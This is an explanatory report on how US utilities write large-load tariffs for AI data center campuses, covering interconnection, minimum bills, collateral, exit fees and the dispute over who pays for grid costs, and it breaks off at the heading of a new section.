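# Large-load tariffs, cost allocation and where frontier AI is built in the United States

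## How an AI campus gets electricity and who sets the terms

A large-load tariff is a utility's approved rates and service rules for customers above a set size, often tens of megawatts or more. Utilities across the United States have been writing these tariffs quickly because a developer can now request as much power for a single data center as a city uses, and state regulators do not want households to pay for new lines and power plants if the data center shrinks, leaves or never opens. The Smart Electric Power Alliance's *What is a Large-Load Tariff?* counts 104 approved or proposed tariffs and service rules in 37 states as of June 30, 2026.

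The people who write these rules are mostly thinking about ratepayers, meaning a utility's ordinary customers. But the rules also apply to companies that train and run the most capable AI models, at sites that draw from a few hundred megawatts to several gigawatts ("frontier campuses"). The rules may therefore affect where companies build frontier AI, and which governments can find out about it, delay it or put conditions on it. Whether they do is disputed, and the dispute is hard to follow without knowing how a campus gets its power.

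### From a piece of land to a working connection

A campus of one gigawatt, or 1,000 megawatts, running at full power all year would use about 8.8 terawatt-hours, nearly a twentieth of what all US data centers used in 2024. *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid*, a Congressional Research Service report by Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt (2026), cites a federal estimate that those data centers used 192 terawatt-hours, about 4.7 percent of the country's electricity.

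The developer begins by buying land or an option on it. In Texas, a 2025 law, Senate Bill 6, requires a large customer to prove that it controls the site, pay at least $100,000 toward the utility's studies and disclose whether it has applied to other Texas utilities (Idaho National Laboratory, 2025). Developers propose the same project to several utilities, which then all plan for a campus that only one of them will serve.

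The customer then sends the local utility a request stating the location, the megawatts, the voltage and the date it wants power. Homes draw power from low-voltage distribution wires, but a load above roughly 20 megawatts normally connects directly to the high-voltage transmission system. The customer and the utility therefore take the request to the owner of the nearby transmission lines, which is often the utility itself. The owner's engineers carry out three studies, according to *Understanding Large Load Interconnection*, an overview by the clean-energy nonprofit RMI, and the customer often has to commit more money at each stage.

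A feasibility study gives a rough cost and date. In the system impact study, which matters most, engineers add the campus to a computer model of the grid and simulate the summer peak, the winter peak and the light-demand hours of spring. They design an upgrade wherever the grid would violate reliability standards, and on a crowded grid some upgrades can be a long way from the campus. A facilities study then produces construction-level designs, equipment specifications and a firmer price. The customer usually pays in full for the substation and line that serve only its site. The cost of upgrades to the shared network often goes into the rates of everyone the transmission provider serves, which is one reason cost allocation is disputed.

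If the customer still wants to go ahead, it signs an interconnection agreement and, in many cases, posts a large deposit. The utility builds its lines and substations while the customer installs the electrical equipment on its own land. After final tests, the utility energizes the site and the campus can draw power.

In these studies, engineers check whether the wires can carry a gigawatt, but not whether there are enough power plants to produce it. The studies also do not set the price of the power. That usually goes into a separate electric service agreement, which some states review in a public proceeding. In Minnesota, according to the Public Utilities Commission's *Very large electric customers and the PUC process*, the customer and the utility draft the agreement, and the utility files it and has to show how the new demand fits its long-term resource plan. State agencies, consumer advocates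 and the public comment, and the commissioners then approve, reject or change the agreement.

Connecting a large load to the grid takes from several months to several years, according to RMI. *Speed to Power*, a Berkeley Lab study of these connections (Kahrl and Frick 2026), reports that American Transmission Company, which owns transmission lines in the upper Midwest, expects planning and studies to take 6 to 18 months. Projects that need a line extension take another 18 to 60 months, for a total of two to six and a half years. Building a data center typically takes several years less than building the grid equipment for it, so a finished data center can be left waiting for a line. Much of the argument about siting concerns this gap.

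The most common way for an AI campus to get electricity is to buy it from the local utility, and most developers prefer this. A developer can also sign a purchase agreement with a particular power plant or build its own plants at the campus (on-site generation). Electricity bought under a purchase agreement still travels over the grid.

### Two ways of organizing the business

In the early 1900s states gave each electric utility a monopoly over a territory, and in return the utility had to serve everyone there at rates a state regulator approved. Most utilities owned everything from the power plant to the meter. Many still do, and a gigawatt campus in their territory deals with a single company. The utility works out which plants and lines it needs, the state's utility commission approves the investments and the rates, and the utility recovers the money from its customers over decades. Louisiana's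 commission, for example, recently approved a project of around 4,000 megawatts for one technology company, and it requires such customers to finance all the new generation themselves, according to a January roundtable summary from NARUC (2026), the state regulators' association.

In the late twentieth century, changes in state and federal policy separated power generation from delivery in many parts of the country. Generating companies there compete to sell power, and the utility mainly delivers it as a regulated monopoly. Kahrl and Frick count thirteen states with full retail competition. A campus in one of them can buy from a competing retail supplier, take the utility's default service or, in some cases, buy directly in the wholesale market. The commission still approves delivery charges, but it generally has no utility power plants to approve because the utility has sold or spun off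 its plants.

In much of the country, a regional grid operator runs the wholesale electricity market. It operates the transmission lines of many utilities as one system and holds auctions among generators. PJM, the largest, covers all or part of 13 states and the District of Columbia, with more than 65 million people. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) covers most of Texas. The Southeast, the Northwest and the Southwest have no such operator, and utilities there run their own systems.

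The areas covered by regional grid operators do not match the areas with retail competition. A campus in Virginia is in PJM's territory but would probably buy its electricity from its utility, which can build plants, sign long-term contracts or buy in PJM's market.

PJM and some other operators also run a capacity market, in which generators sell a promise to be available in a future period, separately from the power they produce. PJM forecasts peak demand, buys enough promises to cover it with a margin and charges the cost to the companies that serve customers. A campus that adds a gigawatt to the forecast therefore raises the amount PJM has to buy, even before the campus draws any power. In a state where one utility owns the plants, the utility instead adds a new plant to its spending plan to meet that demand. Data center demand appears to be one of several causes of the price increases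 in PJM in 2025 and 2026, according to Lawson and colleagues.

### What a campus pays for

A tariff is a public document that a utility files and a regulator approves, and it applies to every customer who qualifies. A special contract is one that a single customer negotiates with the utility, usually with the commission's approval and often partly in secret. States with a lot of data center activity have mostly been moving toward tariffs, though Arkansas still relies on special rates. Regulators at the NARUC roundtable explained that under special contracts, newcomers could not tell what a utility would ask of them, and commissions found it hard to exercise real oversight.

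Either way, the bill has the same few parts. The example below applies a real tariff, El Paso Electric's Schedule 33A for data centers above 50 megawatts, to the imaginary campus in a 30-day winter month when it peaks at 1,000 megawatts and averages 800. Kahrl and Frick reproduce the rates.

| Line of the bill | Rate | Quantity | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer charge | $500 per meter | 1 meter | $500 |
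| Demand charge | $10.53 per kilowatt | 1,000,000 kW | $10,530,000 |
| Energy charge | $0.00264 per kilowatt-hour | 576,000,000 kWh | $1,520,640 |
| Total | | | $12,051,140 |

The demand charge applies to the highest power the customer draws or reserves, and the energy charge applies to the total energy it uses over the month. Load factor is average power divided by peak power, here 80 percent. The total works out to about 2.1 cents per kilowatt-hour. That is low because it appears to exclude fuel. An energy charge of a quarter of a cent is far too low to cover fuel, which utilities usually bill separately.

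If the campus still peaks at 1,000 megawatts but averages only 400, a load factor of 40 percent, it uses half as much energy but its bill falls by only about 6 percent. The demand charge makes up nearly all of the bill because the utility has to build enough plants and lines to meet the peak, and they cost about the same however many hours the customer uses them.

Other customers are at risk when a campus uses far less power than the utility prepared for. If the utility prepares for a gigawatt and the campus never peaks above 100 megawatts, a charge on measured demand brings in about $1.05 million a month, a tenth of what the utility was counting on. Largely for this reason, large-load tariffs include minimum-take clauses, which make the customer pay for a fixed share of the megawatts it reserved.

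El Paso Electric's summer on-peak energy rate is about 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, 57 times the winter rate, so a campus that could pause its work during those hours would save a lot of money.

### Who decides what

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates wholesale power sales and interstate transmission, including the rules of every regional grid operator except ERCOT, whose grid is largely separate from its neighbors'. States regulate retail rates and local distribution, and make most decisions about where power plants go.

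FERC has set the terms for connecting power plants to transmission lines since 2003, but the split between federal and state authority over connecting very large customers is less clear, according to ESIG (2026), a nonprofit association of grid engineers. This October, FERC rejected most of a PJM plan, in part because PJM's rule for cutting power to large customers that lack matching new generation intruded on state jurisdiction (Howland 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). PJM and other grid operators filed new proposals on November 16 (Howland 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

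Within a state, the commission approves the retail rates and large investments of privately owned utilities, and the legislature can change the laws the commission must follow. RMI's *Tariffs for Large Load Customers* (2025) counts at least seven states that had passed laws by October 2025 on how utilities classify, serve or charge very large customers. Utah's law lets a customer of 100 megawatts or more contract with another supplier if the utility cannot serve it in time. Minnesota's law ties tax exemptions for data centers to energy efficiency standards. Governors act less directly, by appointing commissioners in most states and by putting pressure on agencies. Oregon's governor has been trying to get the state's agencies to work together on large connections, and the Oregon participants at the NARUC roundtable said it was not yet clear who was in charge.

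State commissions often have little authority over utilities owned by cities or by their customers. CPS Energy, San Antonio's city-owned utility, runs its own process for large power requests, but those above 75 megawatts must also meet ERCOT's rules. In Washington State, most data centers are in the territory of public utility districts near federal dams, outside the commission's authority. Oregon's regulators have noticed some developers turning to consumer-owned utilities, which have more freedom to manage their queues. Even if a state sets a strict tariff for its private utilities, the next campus may be built in a cooperative's territory, where that tariff doesn't apply.

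The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a corporation owned by the federal government, sets rates through its own board, without approval from a state commission. It supplies about 10 million people in seven southeastern states, largely through more than 150 local power companies. WPLN, Nashville's public radio station, reported that President Trump had appointed a majority of the board's members. In August 2026 the board adopted a new data center rate. According to WPLN, data centers will pay about 10 percent more than they otherwise would have, the public saw one slide on the new rate, and the board asked no questions before voting. TVA (2026) listed a separate approval at the same meeting under the heading "Load Greater than 100 megawatts", with no further detail.

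TVA could not approve large power applications while its board lacked a quorum, according to a statement at a hearing of the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee (2025). Memphis, where Elon Musk's xAI has large data centers, is in TVA's territory (Axios, *TVA pledges to tackle "electric rate fairness" as data center demand surges*, 2026), so the wholesale price of power for a campus there is a federal decision.

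### The two disputes

There is disagreement over how much utilities' terms affect where campuses are built. One view is that developers compare utilities' offers and that the terms influence their choice. The Harvard Electricity Law Initiative's *Extracting Profits from the Public* (2025) describes a national market in which regional utilities compete for data centers and can pass the cost of discounts on to the public. The other view is that developers will accept almost any terms from whoever can connect them soonest, and Lawson and colleagues report that many prefer the fastest supply, whatever it is. On-site generation and new federal rules complicate both views because they may let developers get around a state's terms.

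The other dispute is over whether the governments that grant local approvals for an AI campus gain authority over the AI inside it. Some argue that they do in practice, because a gigawatt campus is too big to hide, too expensive to move and dependent on those approvals for years. Others answer that these officials control nothing important beyond the price and timing of electricity, and that the major decisions about frontier AI belong to the federal government and the companies.

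Local governments mostly decide where data centers can be built, and as of January 2026 no state utility commission did so. In Minnesota, a coalition that included a major data center company wanted the state commission to take over these decisions, apparently to get past local opposition. In Virginia, opponents of data centers wanted the same change, hoping the commission would limit how many came online. Both commissions resisted. Virginia's argued that it does not regulate end-use customers, and a data center of any size is an end-use customer.

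## What a large-load tariff makes the customer promise

When a large customer leaves early or never arrives, the utility can be left with a stranded cost, the unrecovered cost of what it built. Regulators have typically let the utility keep that cost on its books and seek to recover it through later rates, according to the New Mexico Public Regulation Commission's *Large Load Policy & Technical Analysis Survey* (2026). As a result, other customers can end up paying it.

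Each clause in a large-load tariff moves part of this risk to the campus, as three sets of terms show. AEP Ohio, which delivers power in Columbus and many other parts of the state, has had a data center tariff since July 2025. Ohio's utility commission chose between two rival settlements (PUCO 2025). It adopted the one signed by AEP Ohio, the commission's own staff, the state's consumer advocate and Walmart, among others, and rejected the one signed by companies including Microsoft, Amazon and Google.

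Dominion, Virginia's largest electric utility, will start a new rate called GS-5 on January 1, 2027, on terms set by the Virginia State Corporation Commission's *Final Order* (2025). In April 2026, the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission published a model tariff in *Interconnection and Tariffs for Large Load Customers* (2026) as guidance for all the private utilities it oversees.

### Who has to sign, and what it costs to ask

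The size threshold determines who takes on the obligations. AEP Ohio's tariff covers only data centers above 25 megawatts. GS-5 covers any customer of 25 megawatts or more with a load factor of at least 75 percent, so a steel mill that runs in bursts would stay on an older rate. Pennsylvania's model starts at 50 megawatts for one customer, or 100 megawatts for several customers close together.

Pennsylvania's commission kept its threshold at 50 megawatts, agreeing with environmental groups that a higher one might miss customers who strain the grid. Amazon and Google were content with that number. The state's consumer advocate wanted 25 megawatts for the larger utilities and 1 megawatt for small ones. Two utilities, PPL and FirstEnergy, wanted 200 megawatts, because a lower number would catch factories and other ordinary industrial customers. PPL also argued that Pennsylvania had less to protect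 against than states like Indiana, since utilities in Pennsylvania do not build power plants for new customers.

A frontier campus far exceeds all of these thresholds, unless the developer can split it up. AEP Ohio has the strictest rule against splitting, adding together all the new sites that affiliated companies open anywhere in its territory. Dominion combines only adjoining sites. Pennsylvania's model tariff doesn't subtract on-site generation from a campus's size, so a 300-megawatt campus with 280 megawatts of its own gas turbines still counts as 300 megawatts.

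The Pennsylvania model defines a large customer as one connected to the distribution system, while a gigawatt campus would normally connect directly to transmission. Customers must pay for transmission upgrades under the same document, so the commission probably meant to include such a campus, but a developer's lawyers could argue that the definition excludes it.

The developer then pays a study fee, which moves the cost of the engineering from other customers to the developer. AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff*, a summary for applicants, lists the fee as $10,000 for requests under 50 megawatts, $50,000 for those under 100 and $100,000 for anything larger. Developers who didn't pay within 45 days lost their place in line. Because $100,000 is a small expense for a company planning a gigawatt campus, the fee can't do much to discourage speculative requests at that size. The requirements to control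 the land and to sign agreements within 60 days of receiving them from AEP Ohio probably do more.

Pennsylvania's model tariff requires applicants to pay the full cost of their studies, which the utility carries out in two rounds a year. If a study takes longer than six months, the utility must refund half the fee for each further 90 days, and it cannot collect the refund from other customers.

### The minimum bill

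The minimum-take clause works from the contracted demand, the megawatts the campus has reserved:

**billed demand = the larger of (actual peak demand) and (minimum share × contracted demand)**

Suppose a campus contracts for 1,000 megawatts with an 85 percent minimum, at an illustrative demand charge of $10 per kilowatt per month. If it peaks at only 400 megawatts one month, a charge on measured demand would be $4 million. Because of the minimum, the campus pays for 850 megawatts, or $8.5 million, which is $21.25 per kilowatt of peak demand instead of $10.

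The clause guarantees the utility payment for only 850 of the 1,000 megawatts it built for, so if the campus settles permanently at 850 megawatts, other customers pay for the remaining 150.

AEP Ohio's version is more complicated for smaller sites. AEP Ohio (2026), the utility's current tariff book, sets the minimum at 15 megawatts plus 85 percent of everything between 25 and 75 megawatts. Above 75 megawatts, every additional megawatt counts in full toward the minimum until it reaches 85 percent of the total. The minimum is therefore 60 percent at 25 megawatts, 77 percent at 75 megawatts and 85 percent from about 117 megawatts up. Every frontier campus is larger than that, so its minimum is a flat 85 percent.

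Under GS-5, the customer pays for at least 85 percent of its contracted demand in the distribution and transmission charges, and at least 60 percent in the generation charge. If $6 of the illustrative $10 covers wires and $4 covers power plants, the 1,000-megawatt campus that peaks at 400 megawatts owes $5.1 million for wires and $2.4 million for generation. The total is $7.5 million, compared with $8.5 million if the 85 percent minimum also applied to generation. A lower minimum for generation makes some sense, because an idle power plant can still sell into PJM's regional market, whereas a line built to one campus is hard to use for anyone else.

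The generation minimum also applies to new customers who buy their electricity from a competing supplier. The commission reasoned that these customers can come back to Dominion later, and that Dominion has to plan and build years ahead for that possibility. Some parties to the case asked the commission to calculate the minimum on a rolling 12-month average. The commission refused, but it exempted necessary and planned maintenance.

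A monthly minimum gives little protection if the customer can leave the next year, so the tariffs also set a contract length. Ohio's contracts last eight years after a ramp period of up to four. GS-5 contracts run 14 years, including a ramp of up to four. Pennsylvania's model tariff has a ramp of three to five years followed by at least five years at full demand, and the utility can ask for longer if it needs the time to recover its investment.

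The ramp period exists because a campus fills up over several years as buildings and chips arrive. It spares the campus from paying for a full gigawatt while it is half built, and it gives the utility a schedule to hold the campus to. AEP Ohio's tariff requires the customer to contract for at least 50 percent of its final demand in the first year, then 65, 80 and 90 percent, and the 85 percent minimum applies to each step. At $10 per kilowatt, the least the 1,000-megawatt campus could pay over a 12-year contract is:

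| Year | Contracted demand | Minimum billed demand | Minimum charge for the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 MW | 425 MW | $51.0 million |
| 2 | 650 MW | 552.5 MW | $66.3 million |
| 3 | 800 MW | 680 MW | $81.6 million |
| 4 | 900 MW | 765 MW | $91.8 million |
| 5 to 12, each year | 1,000 MW | 850 MW | $102.0 million |
| Whole contract | | | $1,106.7 million |

A customer whose campus never switches on owes more than this. Unless the two sides agree otherwise, AEP Ohio bills that customer for its full contracted demand in every month of the term, which in the example is $10 million a month for 144 months, or $1.44 billion. If AEP Ohio is late, the customer can ask the state commission to adjust the length of the contract.

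### Collateral and the cost of leaving

These promises protect other customers only if the company that made them can pay. Many data center developers rent the finished buildings to large technology companies, and a developer might set up a separate company for each site. Collateral moves the risk of default to the customer, which must put up cash, a bank's letter of credit or a guarantee from a stronger company.

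AEP Ohio requires collateral equal to half of the minimum charges over the contract, about $553 million in the example. It waives this for a customer that has a credit rating of at least A- from S&P and A3 from Moody's and holds more than ten times the required amount in cash. The richest technology companies would probably qualify, but most developers would not.

GS-5 requires collateral of $1.5 million per megawatt, or $1.5 billion for a gigawatt. Good credit can reduce the requirement by up to 70 percent, to $450 million for a gigawatt, and Dominion releases a fourteenth of it each year. Pennsylvania's model tariff instead ties the collateral to the cost of the equipment, and the utility returns it in steps as the campus meets its construction and ramp milestones.

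The exit fee applies to a customer that can pay but wants to leave. AEP Ohio's customers may terminate five years after the ramp ends if they pay 36 months of minimum charges. Leaving early saves them no money, because the contract runs eight years past the ramp. At the earliest exit date three years remain, so the fee equals the minimum charges the customer already owed. In the example, that is $306 million. A customer that stays past the end of the contract must still give three years' notice, so it owes at least three years of minimum charges whenever it decides to leave.

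The three tariffs treat an early departure quite differently. Say the campus had a four-year ramp and closes at the end of its seventh year, and keep the $10 charge the same everywhere:

- In Ohio the exit option isn't open yet, so the customer owes the remaining five years of minimums, or $510 million.
- Under GS-5 it owes minimum charges for the remaining seven years. With the split between wires and generation used above, that is $630 million.
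- In Pennsylvania the customer would have had to give four years' notice. It then owes two years of minimums on the 80 percent of its capacity that the free reduction allowance does not cover, about $154 million. If the utility's spending on the campus, less the revenue received, is larger than that, the customer pays the larger amount.

Reassignment clauses let a customer transfer part of its reserved capacity to another customer, which reduces the first customer's fee and keeps the equipment in use. AEP Ohio will try to transfer up to 25 percent of a contract to another data center that signs the same terms and posts its own collateral. Both companies must state in writing that neither paid the other more than the cost of the transfer, which should stop developers from reserving power just to sell their place. Under GS-5, customers who provide 36 months' notice can give up 20 percent of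 their capacity for free, or 50 percent if a replacement customer takes it. Pennsylvania's model tariff requires the utility to look for new customers for the abandoned capacity and to reduce the fee if it finds them.

### Equipment built for one customer

The minimum bill recovers the utility's costs over years, but tariffs often require payment at the start for equipment that only the campus needs. AEP Ohio's customers sign a letter of agreement before construction, and they must repay all of the build-out costs if they cancel the project or delay it by more than 12 months. This obligation ends when the project is complete, and the minimum charges then apply.

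Pennsylvania's model tariff goes further by making the customer pay for its own connection and for any upgrade to the wider network that would not have been needed without it, even if others benefit. The customer does not pay for upgrades the utility had already planned. But the definitions at the front of the document limit the customer's share to the benefit it receives, so utilities that adopt the model will have to choose between the two rules. The model also lets a large customer build network upgrades itself, to the utility's engineering standards, which may appeal to a developer willing to pay more to finish sooner.

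Under the model, customers of 500 megawatts or more also pay $1 million a year into the utility's universal service program, which helps households that struggle with their bills. This charge is unrelated to the cost of equipment.

### How the terms compare, and how common they are

The last column of the table gives the New Mexico Public Regulation Commission's summary of House Bill 900, which failed in Maryland's legislature in 2025. The bill shows how far some consumer advocates wanted to go. Maryland's Office of People's Counsel, which represents households, supported it.

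| Clause | AEP Ohio (since July 2025) | Dominion GS-5, Virginia (from January 2027) | Pennsylvania model (April 2026) | Maryland House Bill 900 (not passed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Data centers above 25 MW, adding affiliates together | 25 MW or more with a load factor of at least 75% | 50 MW, or 100 MW for a close group | Data centers above 2.5 MW |
| Ramp | Up to 4 years | Up to 4 years | 3 to 5 years | Up to 4 years |
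| Contract length | Ramp plus 8 years | 14 years including ramp | Ramp plus at least 5 years | Ramp plus at least 20 years |
| Minimum share of contracted demand | 85% for large sites | 85% for wires, 60% for generation | 80%, or more if costs require it | 90% for wires |
| Collateral | Half of all minimum charges | $1.5 million per MW, less for good credit | Cost of the connection and network upgrades | Half of all minimum charges |
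| Exit fee | 36 months of minimums, from 5 years after the ramp | All remaining minimums | Up to 5 years of minimums, or unrecovered cost if greater | 120 months of minimums, after year 10 |

Terms like these have quickly become common. The joint database of large-load tariffs maintained by the Smart Electric Power Alliance and the NC Clean Energy Technology Center grew from 77 entries at the end of March 2026 to 104 at the end of June. It held 65 in November 2025, according to the NC Clean Energy Technology Center's *Emerging Trends in Data Center Tariffs and Rate Design Across the U.S.* (2026). Lindemann and Haynes (2026) report in *U.S. Data Center Gold Rush Drives Surge in New Utility Tariffs* that state regulators approved 29 of the tariffs in the database in 2025 alone, compared with 14 between 2018 and 2024. They also found that the minimum size at which the tariffs apply is rising.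 Nearly all the tariffs approved before 2025 started at 25 megawatts or less, while about two-thirds of those approved in 2025 started between 50 and 150 megawatts.

Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the Brattle Group, an economics consultancy, sorted the contents of 55 large-load tariffs into 18 elements. They took the tariffs from a collection of 264 filings that the data company Halcyon had gathered by mid-August 2026. Utility Dive reports that eight of the elements are established, meaning they have appeared in more than two-thirds of large-load tariffs since before January 2025. The eight include the size threshold, minimum contract length, minimum billed demand, collateral and direct assignment of costs.

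Five more are newer and spreading:

- payment in advance for system studies
- a fixed ramp period
- conditions for shrinking a contract
- exit fees
- "hold harmless" provisions, under which the customer makes up any gap between what it paid and what it cost to serve

The newer clauses mostly deal with a campus that opens late, is smaller than planned or leaves, which suggests that utilities have become more worried about whether the expected demand will materialize. Minimum contract terms have also lengthened, from a median of five years in earlier tariffs to 12 years in those proposed since 2025, according to the American Public Power Association. They still vary widely. Entergy Louisiana has a rate with a five-year minimum, and El Paso Electric has proposed one with a 20-year minimum.

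### A campus that never arrives

*Beyond the Headlines* (Bertolacini, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026), a study by the consultancy E3, gives the best available estimate of what these clauses are worth. It models a 100-megawatt data center that signs up for service from Dominion and then never uses any power, and it assumes that Dominion had no spare capacity and built new generation and transmission for the site. Under the previous tariff, Dominion's other customers would be left with a net cost of $415 million in present value. Under GS-5 they would be left with $57 million, about 86 percent less.

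CloudHQ, a data center developer, paid for the study and reviewed it before publication. CloudHQ had also taken part in the Virginia case that produced GS-5, and developers have an interest in showing that the existing protections are enough. E3 says the conclusions are its own. The direction of the result is hard to doubt, since a tariff with a 14-year minimum bill must recover more from an absent customer than a tariff without one. I put less weight on the exact percentage.

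First, the calculation appears to count both the collateral and the 14 years of minimum charges as revenue. The Virginia commission's order provides for Dominion to return cash collateral to the customer. If the collateral only secures the minimum charges, a customer that pays those charges gets its collateral back, so the two should not be added together and the saving would be smaller than 86 percent.

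The second is that most of the money has to come from a company whose project has just failed. The study estimates that collateral from a customer with strong credit would cover most of the first year's expected bills. Beyond that, Dominion would rely on the customer to pay an exit fee worth many years of charges for a site it does not use. A company like Microsoft could pay, but a developer that created a company for this one project might let it go bankrupt.

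The study may also overstate the damage under both tariffs. Its model assumes that Dominion neither finds another customer for the capacity nor sells it into PJM's market, but Bertolacini and colleagues point out that it would probably do one or the other. That point is fair for one 100-megawatt site but weaker if many projects fail together, for example because demand for AI computing falls short of investors' expectations. *Large Load Projects and Tariffs* (2026), from the Edison Electric Institute, the private utilities' trade group, counts more than 71 gigawatts of large-load projects already announced in the territories of the country's private utilities. If a large share of those disappeared in the same year, the replacement customers that reassignment clauses depend on would be scarce, and spare capacity would sell for much less.

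The same study modeled a campus that opens and runs normally. In the base case, its payments exceeded the extra cost of serving it by $37 million, but the result ranged from a $166 million benefit to a $92 million loss, depending on the price of the new power supply. GS-5's clauses guard much more against a campus that never opens than against one that opens and needs expensive new power plants.

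### What the clauses leave with other customers

A GS-5 contract lasts 14 years, but utilities typically finance power plants and lines over 30 to 50 years or more. If a utility pays off a $1 billion power plant in equal yearly amounts over 40 years, $650 million is still outstanding when a 14-year contract ends. If the campus stays, its minimum charges continue. If it leaves and no one replaces it, the remaining customers have to cover the $650 million. Maryland's bill, with its 20 years after the ramp, would have narrowed the gap between the contract and the financing period without closing it.

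Bertolacini and colleagues estimate that a data center's payments would cover the cost of 100 megawatts of new capacity in about 13 years, around three years sooner than payments from the same amount of household demand, because a data center uses power more steadily. By that estimate, a 14-year contract is just long enough. But the estimate assumes that the data center runs at normal levels throughout, and one that pays only the minimum would take longer to cover the cost.

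GS-5's minimum charge leaves out the cost of PJM's capacity market, so a campus that PJM includes in its forecast but that then uses little power can raise that cost without owing a minimum share of it. These clauses also don't address higher market prices for everyone.

The Ohio and Pennsylvania minimums cover wires only, because the utilities there generally don't own the power plants. If a competing generator builds for a campus that never comes, its investors bear the loss. AEP Ohio must still provide a default supply to customers who have no competing supplier, but in August 2026 the Ohio commission put interim limits on it. A data center that wants this supply must give 180 days' notice, and AEP Ohio buys its power separately, at the data center's expense. When market prices rise, this prevents a gigawatt customer from falling back on the supply that AEP Ohio arranged for households.

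Customers with older contracts are exempt from many of the terms. AEP Ohio requires a minimum of 60 percent from data centers that signed before its tariff took effect. Dominion's contract length and collateral rules apply only to customers that sign on or after January 1, 2027, so a developer that signs this month avoids both.

The most important clauses are untested. A customer that signed in Ohio in the first week of the tariff could not use the exit option until the 2030s, and no GS-5 contract has begun. Utility regulators and developers are negotiating over numbers whose effect will be clear only when a large campus fails. Utility Dive reported in 2026 that experts thought it was too early to tell whether the tariffs work as intended.

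## Who pays for the grid: the dispute over cost allocation

Most clauses in a large-load tariff deal with a campus that shrinks, leaves or never opens. But a campus that opens on time and runs for decades can also raise or lower other customers' bills, depending on what it costs to serve and how regulators divide that cost. Consumer advocates and the data center industry disagree about which has happened so far, and states are writing their next round of terms before the dispute is settled.

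### How regulators divide a utility's costs

A utility begins with its revenue requirement, the amount it must collect in a year to cover its expenses and earn an approved profit on its investments. *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (Beer, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes how this total becomes a rate. The utility first sorts its costs by function into power plants, transmission lines, local distribution wires and customer service. It then works out what drives each cost. Fuel costs depend on how much energy customers use, the cost of plants and lines depends mostly on peak demand, and billing costs depend on the number of customers. Each class of customers, such as households or factories, then pays in proportion to its share of whatever drives the cost. Consumer groups and industrial customers contest the numbers, and the state commission decides.

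Suppose a system costs $1 billion a year and its peak demand is 10,000 megawatts. For simplicity, the commission allocates the whole cost by share of peak demand, so each megawatt costs $100,000 a year. Then a 1,000-megawatt campus joins and the peak rises to 11,000 megawatts.

If the campus adds $80 million a year to the system's cost, the total rises to $1,080 million, or about $98,200 per megawatt. The campus pays about $98 million, which is more than the cost it added, and the other customers save about $18 million. If it adds $200 million, the cost per megawatt rises to about $109,100, so the campus pays about $109 million and the others pay about $91 million more than before. The other customers break even at $100 million, the cost of 1,000 megawatts at the old average, so they save money only when the new equipment costs less per megawatt than the existing system.

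| What happens | Total cost | Campus pays | Others pay | Change for others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No campus | $1,000M | none | $1,000M | none |
| Campus adds $80M | $1,080M | $98M | $982M | $18M less |
| Campus adds $200M | $1,200M | $109M | $1,091M | $91M more |
| Campus adds $200M but draws only 500 MW at the peak | $1,200M | $57M | $1,143M | $143M more |
| Utility spends $200M and the campus never comes | $1,200M | nothing | $1,200M | $200M more |

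Each customer's share of the cost depends on its use during a few peak hours, so a campus can lower its share by using less power then. If the utility knows it can rely on that cut, it can build less, and the $200 million shrinks. If the utility builds for the full 1,000 megawatts anyway, the other customers pay more.

A minimum-take clause reduces the loss to other customers if a planned campus is never built. If the campus must pay as though it drew 850 megawatts at the peak, it owes about $94 million, and other customers pay $106 million more instead of $200 million more.

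If the campus draws its full 1,000 megawatts, it causes $200 million of new cost and pays $109 million of it. The other $91 million is a cost shift in the ordinary sense. Beer and colleagues use the term only when regulators allocate costs out of proportion to what caused them, and they treat a rise in the average rate separately. Because the campus pays the same price per megawatt as everyone else, a study using their definition could find no cost shift even though every household's bill goes up.

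### The argument that rates hide a subsidy

Eliza Martin and Ari Peskoe of the Harvard Electricity Law Initiative argue that utilities have both an incentive and a way to make the public pay for data centers. A private utility earns its profit on what it builds, so it has a strong reason to seek customers that need a lot of new equipment. To win such a customer from other utilities, it may offer a price below the cost of service. In a later rate case, it can ask the commission to let it recover the shortfall from customers who cannot switch utilities.

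Special contracts make such a discount hard to detect. Martin and Peskoe reviewed 40 commission proceedings on special contracts with data centers and found that commissions frequently approved them in short orders with little analysis. Commissions tend to grant a utility's request to keep the terms confidential. Few outside parties take part, because it is expensive and any effect on their own bills is indirect. The commission then has only the utility's estimate of what one customer costs to serve, which depends heavily on the method. A utility could justify a low price by counting only the extra cost of serving the campus, then use average costs to divide up the rest in a rate case.

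Some states do not require the price to cover the cost. Kansas lets its regulators approve a special rate for reasons such as jobs and tax revenue. Mississippi has taken away its commission's authority to review contracts between a utility and a data center.

The Harvard paper's clearest example of a deliberate cost shift does not involve data centers. Duke Energy, one of the country's largest utilities, was competing with a more efficient power plant developer for a large customer and offered that customer a new contract with a $325 million discount. Duke's internal documents contained a plan to "shift the cost of the discount" to its other customers. The plan became public only because the developer sued Duke under antitrust law.

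This shows that a utility can hide a subsidy and that one utility has planned to, but not how many data center contracts contain a hidden subsidy. Martin and Peskoe accept that a data center could in theory be overpaying, but they think it unlikely because a high price would not attract new data centers.

Their evidence on transmission is stronger because the formulas are public. In December 2023, PJM approved $5 billion of transmission projects, citing power plant retirements and data center growth, mainly in Virginia. It divided half of the cost among the region's utilities by their share of demand, and the other half by a computer estimate of which utilities benefit. About half of the total went to Virginia's utilities and about a tenth to Maryland's. Maryland's formulas then assign households an average of 66 percent of transmission costs. On those figures, Maryland households would pay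 roughly $330 million toward building lines that PJM needed partly because of data centers in another state. Those households also benefit, since new lines make the whole network more reliable.

The same thing happens within a single state. Virginia commission staff reviewed a $23 million project for one data center and concluded that it would almost certainly not be needed yet without the data center. Under the rates then in force, households would pay about half the cost.

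The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, identified 130 local transmission projects tied to data center connections in seven PJM states in 2024, at a cost of about $4.4 billion, according to a review of its work by Beer and colleagues. The planning documents described only six as having no cost to other customers. Beer and colleagues object that data centers may have repaid some of the money through special contracts or other payments that those documents leave out, but they still treat the count as evidence of a serious problem with transparency and incentives.

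### The argument that large customers lower bills

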